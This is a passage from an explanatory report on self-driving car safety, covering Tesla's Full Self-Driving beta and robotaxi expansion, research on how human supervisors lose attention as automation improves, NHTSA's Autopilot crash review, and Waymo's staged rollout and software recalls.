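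Consumer Reports had not yet driven the new version. The videos that owners chose to post show that the faults existed in software on public roads, but they are not a reliable measure of how often the faults occurred. Missy Cummings, an automation researcher then at Duke University, thought the car was struggling either to recognise objects or to decide what to do about them.

Argo AI, Cruise and Waymo told Consumer Reports that they kept their tests to private tracks, used trained safety drivers, or did both. Tesla's customers had no training. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because Uber's operator in the Tempe crash had also been trained.

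The article also objected that other road users had never enrolled in the test. Bryan Reimer, who studies vehicle automation at MIT, added that these people don't even know they are near a test vehicle, whereas the Tesla driver may know something about the added risk. A better warning to the owner would not have changed this, so other road users had to depend on the software, the driver's attention or limits on use for protection.

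In a separate CleanTechnica article, a supporter answered that untrained users are the whole point of a beta, because only they will find all the situations that professionals don't think of. The article illustrates this with a family story about the Citroën 2CV. In the story, Citroën first lent prototypes to its mechanics, who looked after them so well that the faults stayed hidden. Later it gave test cars to farmers who had only ever used horses. The farmers changed gear without the clutch, stood on the brake and accelerator together in wooden shoes, and broke everything that could break, and the resulting car was famously robust.

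The story is a good explanation of why closed testing misses problems. But when a farmer ruined a clutch, the loss fell mostly on Citroën, whereas a customer who misuses driving software may hit a stranger. According to the article, a developer also isn't ready for a beta if it can still improve its product by testing in-house. That standard counts against Tesla, because a professional tester could find faults such as taking the wrong lane after a turn or driving at a parked car.

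In September 2021 Tesla was preparing to give many more owners access to its Full Self-Driving beta, while NHTSA was investigating why Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, said "basic safety issues have to be addressed" before Tesla expanded the beta to other city streets and other areas. She also called the name Full Self-Driving "misleading and irresponsible" (Loveday, 2021, *NTSB Chief Says Tesla Should Focus On 'Basic Safety Issues'*).

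She wanted Tesla to fix the problems that the existing system had revealed before giving a harder version to more people. This did not rule out public testing, and advocates of early release promise the same order. Earlier in the year, the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) had raised both public-road testing and operating limits with the regulator. Tesla went ahead with the wider release despite her objection.

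### The Safety Score, wide release and a new name

Later that September Tesla introduced an entry test. An owner who wanted the beta pressed a request button in the car, and Tesla then rated that person's driving on a scale up to 100. This Safety Score combined five measures:

- how often the car gave a forward-collision warning
- how often the driver braked hard
- how often the driver turned sharply
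- how much time the driver spent too close to the car ahead
- whether Autopilot had shut itself off after the driver ignored repeated warnings

In October 2021 Tesla admitted about a thousand owners with perfect scores to the beta, then lowered the threshold in steps. This was the closest Tesla came to staged expansion with its customer software, because it started with a small group and left time to look for problems before admitting the next one.

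However, the score mostly measured the wrong skill for supervising the automation. Four of its five measures described how well someone drove by hand. Only the last concerned how they behaved while the automation drove, and it registered only people who had ignored several warnings in a row. Someone who brakes gently and keeps a good distance for weeks can still stop watching once the car does the driving.

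In November 2022 Tesla stopped requiring a minimum safety score and offered the Full Self-Driving beta to anyone in North America who had bought the package. By early 2023 about 400,000 customers in the United States and Canada had it, and they still chose which roads to use it on.

In spring 2024 Tesla replaced "Beta" in the name with "Supervised", but the driver's duty to supervise the car stayed the same. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a more honest name because it mentions that duty, although "Supervised" conflicts with "Full Self-Driving". Tesla was still using the name in November 2026, when it was updating version 15, according to Teslarati's *Welcome to Vice City* (2026).

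### Tesla's own taxis

Tesla began its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each carrying an employee as a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). One early passenger, quoted by Fortune (2025), described a 42-minute ride as almost perfect, except that the monitor had to step in at a railway crossing.

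In January 2026 Tesla offered its first rides without a monitor in the car. Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* reported that Tesla vehicles with monitors inside were following these taxis, and concluded that Tesla had only moved its supervisors to another car. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*, however, noted that a passenger had seen a chase car but nobody had officially confirmed its purpose. Tesla took months to remove the monitors from the rest of its taxis. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without them.

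Tesla then also removed the steering wheel and pedals, in its two-seat Cybercab. Curry's *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (2026) reports that Tesla was testing it on Austin's public roads by July. Commercial service began on 3 September 2026 with what NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) calls "a small number" of vehicles. International Business Times' *Tesla Starts Paid Cybercab Rides in Austin* reports that Texas records had shown about 45 Cybercabs in late August. The launch was by invitation only, but the public could later hail one through Tesla's app. Passengers can't take over the driving, but they can press a button that makes the car pull over and connects them to support staff.

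Tesla put limits on these taxis that it never put on its customers' cars. They operate only inside mapped areas, at low speeds and off the motorways, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish account of the Cybercab's first two months. When Tesla tests the Cybercab at motorway speed, it puts a test driver at the wheel. So Tesla restricts where its software can drive when nobody in the car can correct it.

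Tesla has not always presented the boundaries as a safety measure. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026) reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in October that there was "no fundamental reason that we are limited to Austin" and pointed to the supply of cars. Tesla expanded to Dallas on 19 November.

In November Tesla also began inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990, plus a monthly subscription. Owners will be able to use it only inside the Robotaxi areas, while Model Y owners still choose where to turn on Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

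### How far the driverless service extends

By the start of December 2026, Tesla was serving Robotaxi passengers only in Texas and Florida, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). The mileage below is Tesla's own count of miles driven with no safety employee aboard between 22 January and 18 October, as reported in Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026).

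| City | Taxi service opened | Cybercab rides | Miles with no employee aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | June 2025, with monitors | From 3 September 2026 | 2,118,015 |
| Dallas | April 2026 | From 19 November 2026 | 608,130 |
| Houston | April 2026 | Not yet | 225,964 |
| Miami | July 2026 | Due 10 December 2026 | 46,262 |
| Orlando | By October 2026 | Not yet | 61,053 |
| Tampa | By October 2026 | Not yet | 53,117 |
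| San Antonio | 9 November 2026 | Not yet | Opened after the count |

Austin accounts for about two thirds of these miles and the three Florida cities for about 5%, so a list of cities makes the service look more evenly spread than it is. Tesla's service areas also vary in size, with 274 square miles in San Antonio and about 59 in Miami after a November expansion that nearly doubled the Miami zone.

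The number of Tesla autonomous vehicles registered in Texas grew from 42 in May to 1,507 on 17 November, of which 773 were Cybercabs, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a partly crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles across the Robotaxi network in early December.

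The number of these cars that still carry a monitor is harder to establish. When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in San Antonio, it did not say whether safety staff would be aboard, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. Its ride-hailing cars in the San Francisco Bay Area have human drivers because Tesla lacks the permits for driverless passenger service in California. EVwire (2026) put that fleet at roughly 657 cars, far more than Tesla then had running without supervision.

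Kothari also notes that Tesla did not say whether its claim of 10 million autonomous miles, made on 2 December, includes supervised driving. It probably does, because the counter for miles without an employee aboard stood at about 3.6 million on 25 October. To reach 10 million such miles by 2 December, the taxis would have had to average nearly 170,000 miles a day, more than twice their pace in the week before 25 October. The registered fleet in Texas grew by more than half in that time, so this isn't impossible, but each car would also have had to drive considerably more.

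A taxi with nobody from Tesla aboard may still have a human supervisor outside the car. Tesla's method for counting collisions includes any that happen while a remote operator is assisting the car or has taken control of it.

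## Why people watch less as automation gets better

Uber's test operators had to watch the car and step in when it made a mistake, as Tesla's customers do now, and this gets harder as the software improves. Drivers stay alert and in practice when the car goes wrong every few minutes, but when it goes wrong once in several weeks, they have almost nothing to do and can usually get away with not watching. So a more reliable car can be more dangerous overall if the driver's attention falls faster than the car's error rate.

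Laboratory and road studies give good evidence that people monitor automation poorly and get worse at it as they get used to it. There is weaker evidence that each improvement in the software makes them watch even less.

### How rare failures lead to late takeovers

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained most of the mechanism in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate. Those tasks are usually checking that the automation is working and taking over when it isn't.

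When failures are rare, the operator gets little practice at taking over. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Bainbridge also mentioned a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

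Operators also have little reason to watch when failures are rare. In an invented example, a car makes one dangerous mistake per 100 miles, and its driver looks at a phone for five seconds at 60 mph. The car covers a twelfth of a mile in that time, so the chance of a mistake during the glance is about 1 in 1,200. At one mistake per 1,000 miles, the chance drops to about 1 in 12,000. The driver can look away thousands of times without consequence, and each time makes looking away seem safe.

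Attention also drifts for reasons unrelated to incentives. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a written log didn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

People who are watching less take over late. Someone controlling a process keeps track of its state and what will probably happen next. Manual operators in some plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but a driver who looks up from a phone may have two seconds. Automation can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it until it no longer can. When Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the crash on average, according to Fortune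 (2022).

Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Uber's operator in Tempe had plenty of experience supervising a car that rarely needed intervention.

### The laboratory evidence

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of this account in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

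For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was detecting substantially fewer of the routine's failures than the second. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

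The experiment mainly compared steady automation with changing automation, though it is often cited as evidence that reliable automation makes people careless. The steady group included people whose automation had low reliability throughout. This suggests that predictability causes much of the problem, because people settle on a level of checking and stop revising it. Software that improves from month to month probably also becomes more predictable to the driver, though the experiment didn't test that.

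The single-task result suggests that people can watch an automated system well for half an hour if they do nothing else. Watching is officially a Level 2 driver's main job, but drivers also have phones, food and passengers, and automation gives them more time for all of these.

In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, sixteen volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, supervised automation of varying reliability. The researchers expected people's minds to wander more when the automation was more reliable, but found no relationship between the two. This is evidence against a simple rule that attention falls with every gain in reliability. It doesn't contradict the 1993 result, because the sample was small and a person's mind can wander while their eyes stay on the task.

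### When better software makes the pair worse

The interaction between software and supervisor comes down to a multiplication:

uncaught failures per mile = failures per mile × share of failures the supervisor misses

A failure counts as missed if the supervisor never notices it or notices too late to prevent harm. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| System | Miles per failure | Share missed | Miles per uncaught failure |
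|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 100 | 2% | 5,000 |
| Improved version, attention falls sharply | 1,000 | 30% | 3,333 |
| Improved version, attention falls less | 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| Much better version, nobody watching | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |

In the second row, the software fails a tenth as often as the early version, but the driver misses a share of those failures that is fifteen times as large. Uncaught failures are therefore one and a half times as frequent, even though a test of the software alone would show a large improvement.

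A driver can pay less attention and the car can still become safer, as long as the share of failures the driver misses grows by a smaller factor than the software's failure rate shrinks. If the software became ten times as reliable, the driver in this example could go from missing 2% of failures to missing just under 20%, and the car would still be safer than before.

The harm from inattention is also limited, because at worst the driver misses every failure. Once the software fails less than once per 5,000 miles, it is safer than the early version even if the driver is asleep. The danger lies in between, when a system works well enough that people stop watching but still fails too often to drive alone. A developer that releases each small improvement will pass through that range with customers at the wheel.

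The formula wrongly treats all failures as equal. Engineers tend to fix common faults first, so the remaining ones may be stranger and harder for a driver to recognise. The share of failures that drivers miss is also hard to measure. Crashes leave records, but a manufacturer that logs every takeover can't always tell whether the driver caught a mistake or wanted to change lanes.

### Complacency, overtrust and deliberate misuse

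People fail to supervise automation for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

A complacent driver knows that the car needs watching but watches it less after weeks without trouble. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research organisation, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied people who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for a month. The drivers had received training on the car's systems. They were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using Pilot Assist at the end of the month as at the beginning, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Reminding these drivers to pay attention would probably achieve little.

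Overtrust involves a mistaken belief about what the system can do. A driver who expects Autopilot to hold the lane on a wet road might switch it on and still watch the road closely. If the tyres lose their grip, the car may leave the lane too quickly for watching to help much. Accurate information can reduce overtrust, and a misleading name can increase it. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver isn't in control, and noted that competitors generally preferred words such as "assist" or "team".

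Very high reliability can also lead professionals to underestimate the chance of an error. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes this tendency in people who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours.

Deliberate misuse means knowing the rule and working around it. For example, *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describes how some drivers place an object on the steering wheel so that the car's sensor registers a hand. These drivers don't need a reminder, but a sensor that is harder to fool or a system that switches itself off might stop them.

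An observer can't always tell whether drivers stop watching because they believe the car can manage alone or despite knowing it can't. In an IIHS survey, regular users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot said they were more likely to do things like eating or texting while using the system. Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* describes these users as often treating their cars as fully self-driving, though some may have known the car couldn't manage alone and texted anyway.

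### How drivers change over a month

Google saw its own employees' attention lapse in a 2013 trial. Later studies used in-car cameras to measure the drop in attention in more detail.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 people in the Boston area who each drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks. Analysts coded video of motorway driving second by second, noting when drivers handled a phone, ate, used the car's controls or had both hands off the wheel. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to do these things with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually.

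The drivers took part in three successive groups. In the first two groups, distraction and hands-free driving with Pilot Assist increased between the first two weeks and the next two. The third group was highly distracted from the start, and its members were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

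This study also happens to offer a rough test of whether drivers watch less as the software improves. Volvo dealers updated the cars between the first and second groups, and a researcher who knew the system noticed that the automatic steering now cut out less often. Across all their motorway driving, with and without automation, the second group spent 11.8% of the time on distracting tasks, compared with 13.4% for the first. If attention depended only on reliability, that share should have risen. The third group reached 22.6% after another update, but that update also added more urgent warnings. The researchers had also changed how they recruited the third group, and its training emphasised the benefits of automation instead of its limits. With nine or ten people in each group, the study can't separate the effects of these changes. It supports the claim that drivers are less attentive when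 the automation is on, but gives no clear evidence that their attention falls with each upgrade.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examined how drivers respond to a car's attention warnings. Fourteen people with no experience of partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The car used the force on the steering wheel as its measure of attention. If it detected no force for a while, it flashed a message on the screen, then added beeps, and finally slowed down and disabled Autopilot's steering for the rest of the trip.

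The drivers set off 3,858 of these reminders, about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders that ended at the silent first stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that went further fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore a reminder before it escalated. They took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended than in the first week. Around the silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and glances away from both the road and the car's screen rose by 9 points.

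These results cover only the seconds around each reminder, and the study didn't measure crashes. Twelve of the 14 drivers were men, and all were new to the car, so experienced owners may behave differently. IIHS and MIT also didn't compare the same people with and without reminders. Still, they recorded the adaptation directly, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one questionnaire or one crash.

### What NHTSA found in the Autopilot crashes

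NHTSA's investigation EA22002 is the largest official review of what happened when supervision of driver assistance failed. NHTSA opened it in August 2021 because Teslas had crashed into parked emergency vehicles, and closed it in April 2024, after Tesla recalled the cars to strengthen their warnings.

The agency reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Autopilot might have been in use. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it set aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated to the inquiry. (Its table of crashes shows that this remainder also included 75 involving the Full Self-Driving beta.) That left 467 crashes in three groups:

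- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role. All 13 were in the first group.

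The timing of the frontal crashes is the best evidence that drivers weren't watching. In 109 cases, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible before impact. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19 of those. A car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 crashes where the agency examined what drivers did, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

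The accidental shut-offs have a different cause. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autopilot stopped steering but could keep controlling the speed, and some drivers apparently didn't realise they had to steer. Competing systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering while the driver turned the wheel, then resumed it. Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched its steering off, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving. The design of the controls can therefore weaken supervision even before the driver gets bored.

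NHTSA's review doesn't show whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous. It gives no crash rate, because Tesla didn't know about every crash. Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which airbags or similar devices had gone off, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. The review also has no comparison group of similar drivers on similar roads without Autopilot. Distracted people hit stationary vehicles in ordinary cars too, and the review doesn't show how many of the drivers using Autopilot would have been looking at the road if they had been driving themselves.

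It also can't supply the missed share in the formula, because NHTSA started from crashes, so the file leaves out any driver who noticed a stopped fire engine and braked normally. Drivers may well have corrected Autopilot many more times than they failed to. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a related criticism of safety research in general, that it treats the variability of human behaviour as a liability when it is also an indispensable asset.

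NHTSA's investigation found that hundreds of drivers crashed when the supervision Autopilot depended on had failed, and many had several seconds in which to react. But it doesn't show that attention fell as Autopilot improved. Crashes in which drivers reacted late or not at all occurred across all versions of Tesla's hardware, and without the miles driven on each version, nobody can tell whether such crashes became more or less common.

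### Would better driver monitoring solve the problem?

One objection is that Tesla used a poor sensor. Force on the steering wheel is a bad measure of attention, and a camera that tracks the driver's eyes should do better.

The evidence against steering-wheel sensors is strong. Earlier in its inquiry, NHTSA looked at 11 crashes in which the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of the cars had given no attention warning until the last minute before the collision, and four never gave one, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*. The sensors can also trigger reminders when the driver already has a hand on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues found this in about half of the silent reminders they could code.

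Sumwalt (2019), then chairman of the NTSB, made the same criticism to the Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles*. Before the fatal 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, the sensor detected steering force for only 2% of the time that Autopilot was on. Sumwalt accepted that this suggested a very disengaged driver, but added that a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where someone is looking.

Tesla's reminders were also slow to escalate. In the Model 3 study, when a reminder went beyond the first stage, the silent message had lasted 13 seconds on average, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 380 metres. A driver looking at a phone wouldn't see the message. Drivers who did see it looked at the screen to read it, so the share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77% before a silent reminder to 56% during it. Playing a sound at the start, or putting the message closer to the driver's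 line of sight, might reduce these problems.

These are faults of particular designs, and some of the same study's results are encouraging. The drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated, and the number of times the car disabled its steering fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, though one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 cases. If drivers can learn the limits of a lax system, they can presumably learn those of a strict one. Monitoring also doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In the invented example above, keeping the missed share at 10% instead of 30% made the improved car twice as safe as the early one.

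IIHS tested 14 driver-assistance systems from nine brands in March 2024 and found most of them too easy to misuse, according to Green Car Reports.

Even a very good camera would solve only part of the problem. It can measure where a driver's eyes point, but Mueller and colleagues note that no product on the market can detect what the driver is thinking. Someone can stare at the road and fail to take in the stopped lorry ahead. Monitoring also doesn't replace the practice drivers lose to automation, although they could keep some of it by regularly driving by hand. Nor does it give drivers more time to react. In eight of the 109 crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for less than two seconds, and even an attentive driver might only have reduced the force of the impact. Bainbridge didn't think a human supervisor was a solution for failures that develop within seconds. She wanted a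 reliable automatic response, and thought engineers shouldn't build the system if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

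## Waymo's staged expansion: limiting where and when the car drives

Google, whose self-driving project began in 2009 and later became Waymo, decided early that it could not rely on human supervisors. Around 2013 it lent some employees cars with highway driver assistance for their commutes. The employees had promised to keep watching the road, and they knew a camera was recording them. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the recordings showed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph. He said they found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around the car. After the trial, Google stopped developing features that needed a driver as the backup.

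The trial was informal, and Krafcik described it four years later, when Waymo was competing with companies that sold driver assistance. But the behaviour resembles what IIHS and MIT later measured in Volvo and Tesla drivers. Waymo still holds the view it formed then. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* calls the idea of improving driver assistance until it becomes full autonomy "a false summit".

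Taking out the driver solves the problem of keeping them attentive, but it also removes the person who catches the software's errors. Waymo instead limits where and when the car drives, and loosens those limits in steps as it judges the software ready.

### How Waymo adds a city

Waymo starts in each new city with people at the wheel. For its German launch, announced in August 2026, it planned to begin by mapping the city's streets and testing with specialist drivers, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). After this stage, Waymo usually removes the driver and carries only its own employees. It then opens the service to some members of the public, and eventually to everyone in the service area.

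The map gives the software a detailed record of the road before the car arrives. Waymo compares it to a memory, which leaves the onboard computer free to deal with anything new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The map also helps Waymo launch without a driver, because the company can check the software against a known set of streets.

Waymo also introduced freeway rides gradually. In November 2025 it began offering them to selected riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. A reporter tried to book one in Los Angeles but couldn't get it, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. A passenger who did get a ride said the car kept mostly to the right-hand lanes and stayed within the 65 mph limit.

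Before widening a limit, Waymo reviews whether the software is ready. Its published general method is to build a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system poses no unreasonable risk in a particular setting. The argument covers the hardware, the driving behaviour and how the company runs the service. The evidence comes from simulation, closed courses and public roads, and Waymo says it adds expert judgment to the numbers. Waymo's "10 lessons" post doesn't include the results required to pass, so outsiders can see what kinds of evidence the company weighs but not whether a particular launch passed easily or narrowly.

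Waymo's software recall reports to NHTSA give more detail on these reviews. A Field Safety Committee examines incidents on the road and can restrict driving, and a separate Safety Board decides on recalls. Both consist of Waymo's own people, so the company proposes the expansion, sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. States can also refuse or withdraw permission, as California later did.

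### The remote staff

When Waymo's software can't resolve a situation, the car contacts a remote employee, who can answer a question or suggest a path while the software keeps driving. The employee's task is easier than a Level 2 driver's in one respect, because the employee doesn't have to notice the problem. But the arrangement fails if the software doesn't detect that it needs help, and it depends on few cars needing help at once.

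A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 broke the second condition. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, describes how a fire at a substation cut power to more than 137,000 customers and turned off traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and goes in turn, but many froze, and their requests for help overwhelmed the remote staff. Cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 by hand. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line.

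The blackout affected streets that Waymo had mapped and driven for years, so restricting where the cars could drive did not help. Mayor Daniel Lurie had to ask Waymo's co-chief executive to suspend the service, which she did. San Francisco's administration has since concluded that the cars work well in ordinary conditions and badly in unusual ones, and it now uses virtual boundaries to keep them away from large events.

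### From Chandler to 15 metropolitan areas

Waymo first sent cars onto public roads with nobody at the wheel in 2017, in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix with wide streets and little rain. It did not open driverless rides to the general public in the area until October 2020. It opened them to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. At the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers in those three areas and in Austin and Atlanta, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

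Waymo then added ten more metropolitan areas in about eleven months. By November 2026 it was running driverless rides in 15, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026 (UA.News' *Компанія Waymo відкрила підліткам доступ до роботаксі у шести містах США*). The fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, and has since passed 200 million by Waymo's count.

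Recall reports also show roughly how the fleet has grown, because Waymo's cars share their software and a fault usually affects nearly all of them.

| Date of report | Fault | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Entering flooded roads | 3,791 |
| July 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
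| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Moving off against a police officer's hand signal | 4,488 |

Waymo owns all of these cars, so it can correct the software or tighten the limits remotely.

### School buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, a software update caused Waymo's cars to start driving past such buses.

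Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had long programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that had detected a school bus and correctly stopped for it sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus. It then drove on, wrongly putting the rule against obstructing buses ahead of the rule to stop for them.

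Waymo releases its software in stages, as it does its territory. It didn't deploy the August release broadly until mid-September. The first case it later traced to the fault happened on 22 September, so the smaller release hadn't revealed the problem. Waymo found that case through its own monitoring, without a police citation. Engineers identified the cause in October, the Field Safety Committee approved an urgent correction on 30 October, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. The company's report lists no temporary limit on driving during school bus hours. By Waymo's count, police issued 12 citations for this behaviour, and no car hit anyone.

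The school districts counted more incidents. CBS News reported that by 5 December, Austin's district knew of 20 that school year and Atlanta's knew of six. In one Austin case, the car passed while a student was still in the road. BGR reported that at least five of the Austin violations came after Waymo told the district it had fixed the software. Installing the fix took 12 days, so some of those cars may not have had it yet, but CBS News reported a 20th citation after Waymo said the installation was finished.

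The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo may have corrected only one of several causes. It defined the defect in its report as stopping or slowing for a bus and then moving off too soon, which leaves out a car that never responds to the bus.

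Expanding in geographic stages can fail to catch a fault like this. A company may take years to enter a city carefully, then change how its cars drive in all its cities within weeks. Waymo's tests in Austin before it carried passengers there used older software.

### Floods, hand signals and the child in Santa Monica

Operating limits worked better against floods, at least at first. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but kept going. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it changed its maps and weather controls the same day to rule out driving in more combinations of place and weather. It applied the change to all 3,791 vehicles at once, while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

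A human-driven fleet could hardly react that fast. But in May Waymo had to pause service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April limits evidently hadn't covered every road that could flood, or every storm, since maps and forecasts can be used to exclude a danger only if someone predicts where it will be.

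Nobody can do that for a police officer directing traffic. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car reached a junction where officers were controlling traffic by hand, understood the signal to stop, and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction, as Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* recounts from the recall documents. The software had failed to keep the instruction in force once it lost sight of the person who gave it. (Uber's software in Tempe had a related weakness, since it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.)

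According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. Until then, it had no practical way to keep its cars out of every junction where an officer might step into the road. Waymo knows of no other collision from this fault.

The January 2026 collision with a child is harder to classify. A Waymo car struck the child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. The injuries were minor, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026). Waymo said the child ran out from behind a parked SUV and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

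That estimate is a reasonable comparison of how well the car and a human driver brake, but it assumes that both approach at the same speed. A cautious driver outside a school might have been going more slowly before any child appeared. Streets near schools are an ordinary part of a city service, so Waymo had already judged its software ready for them. Whether the collision shows a fault in that judgment depends on how cautiously the car should have been driving beforehand.

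### Freeways: the same fault after three corrections

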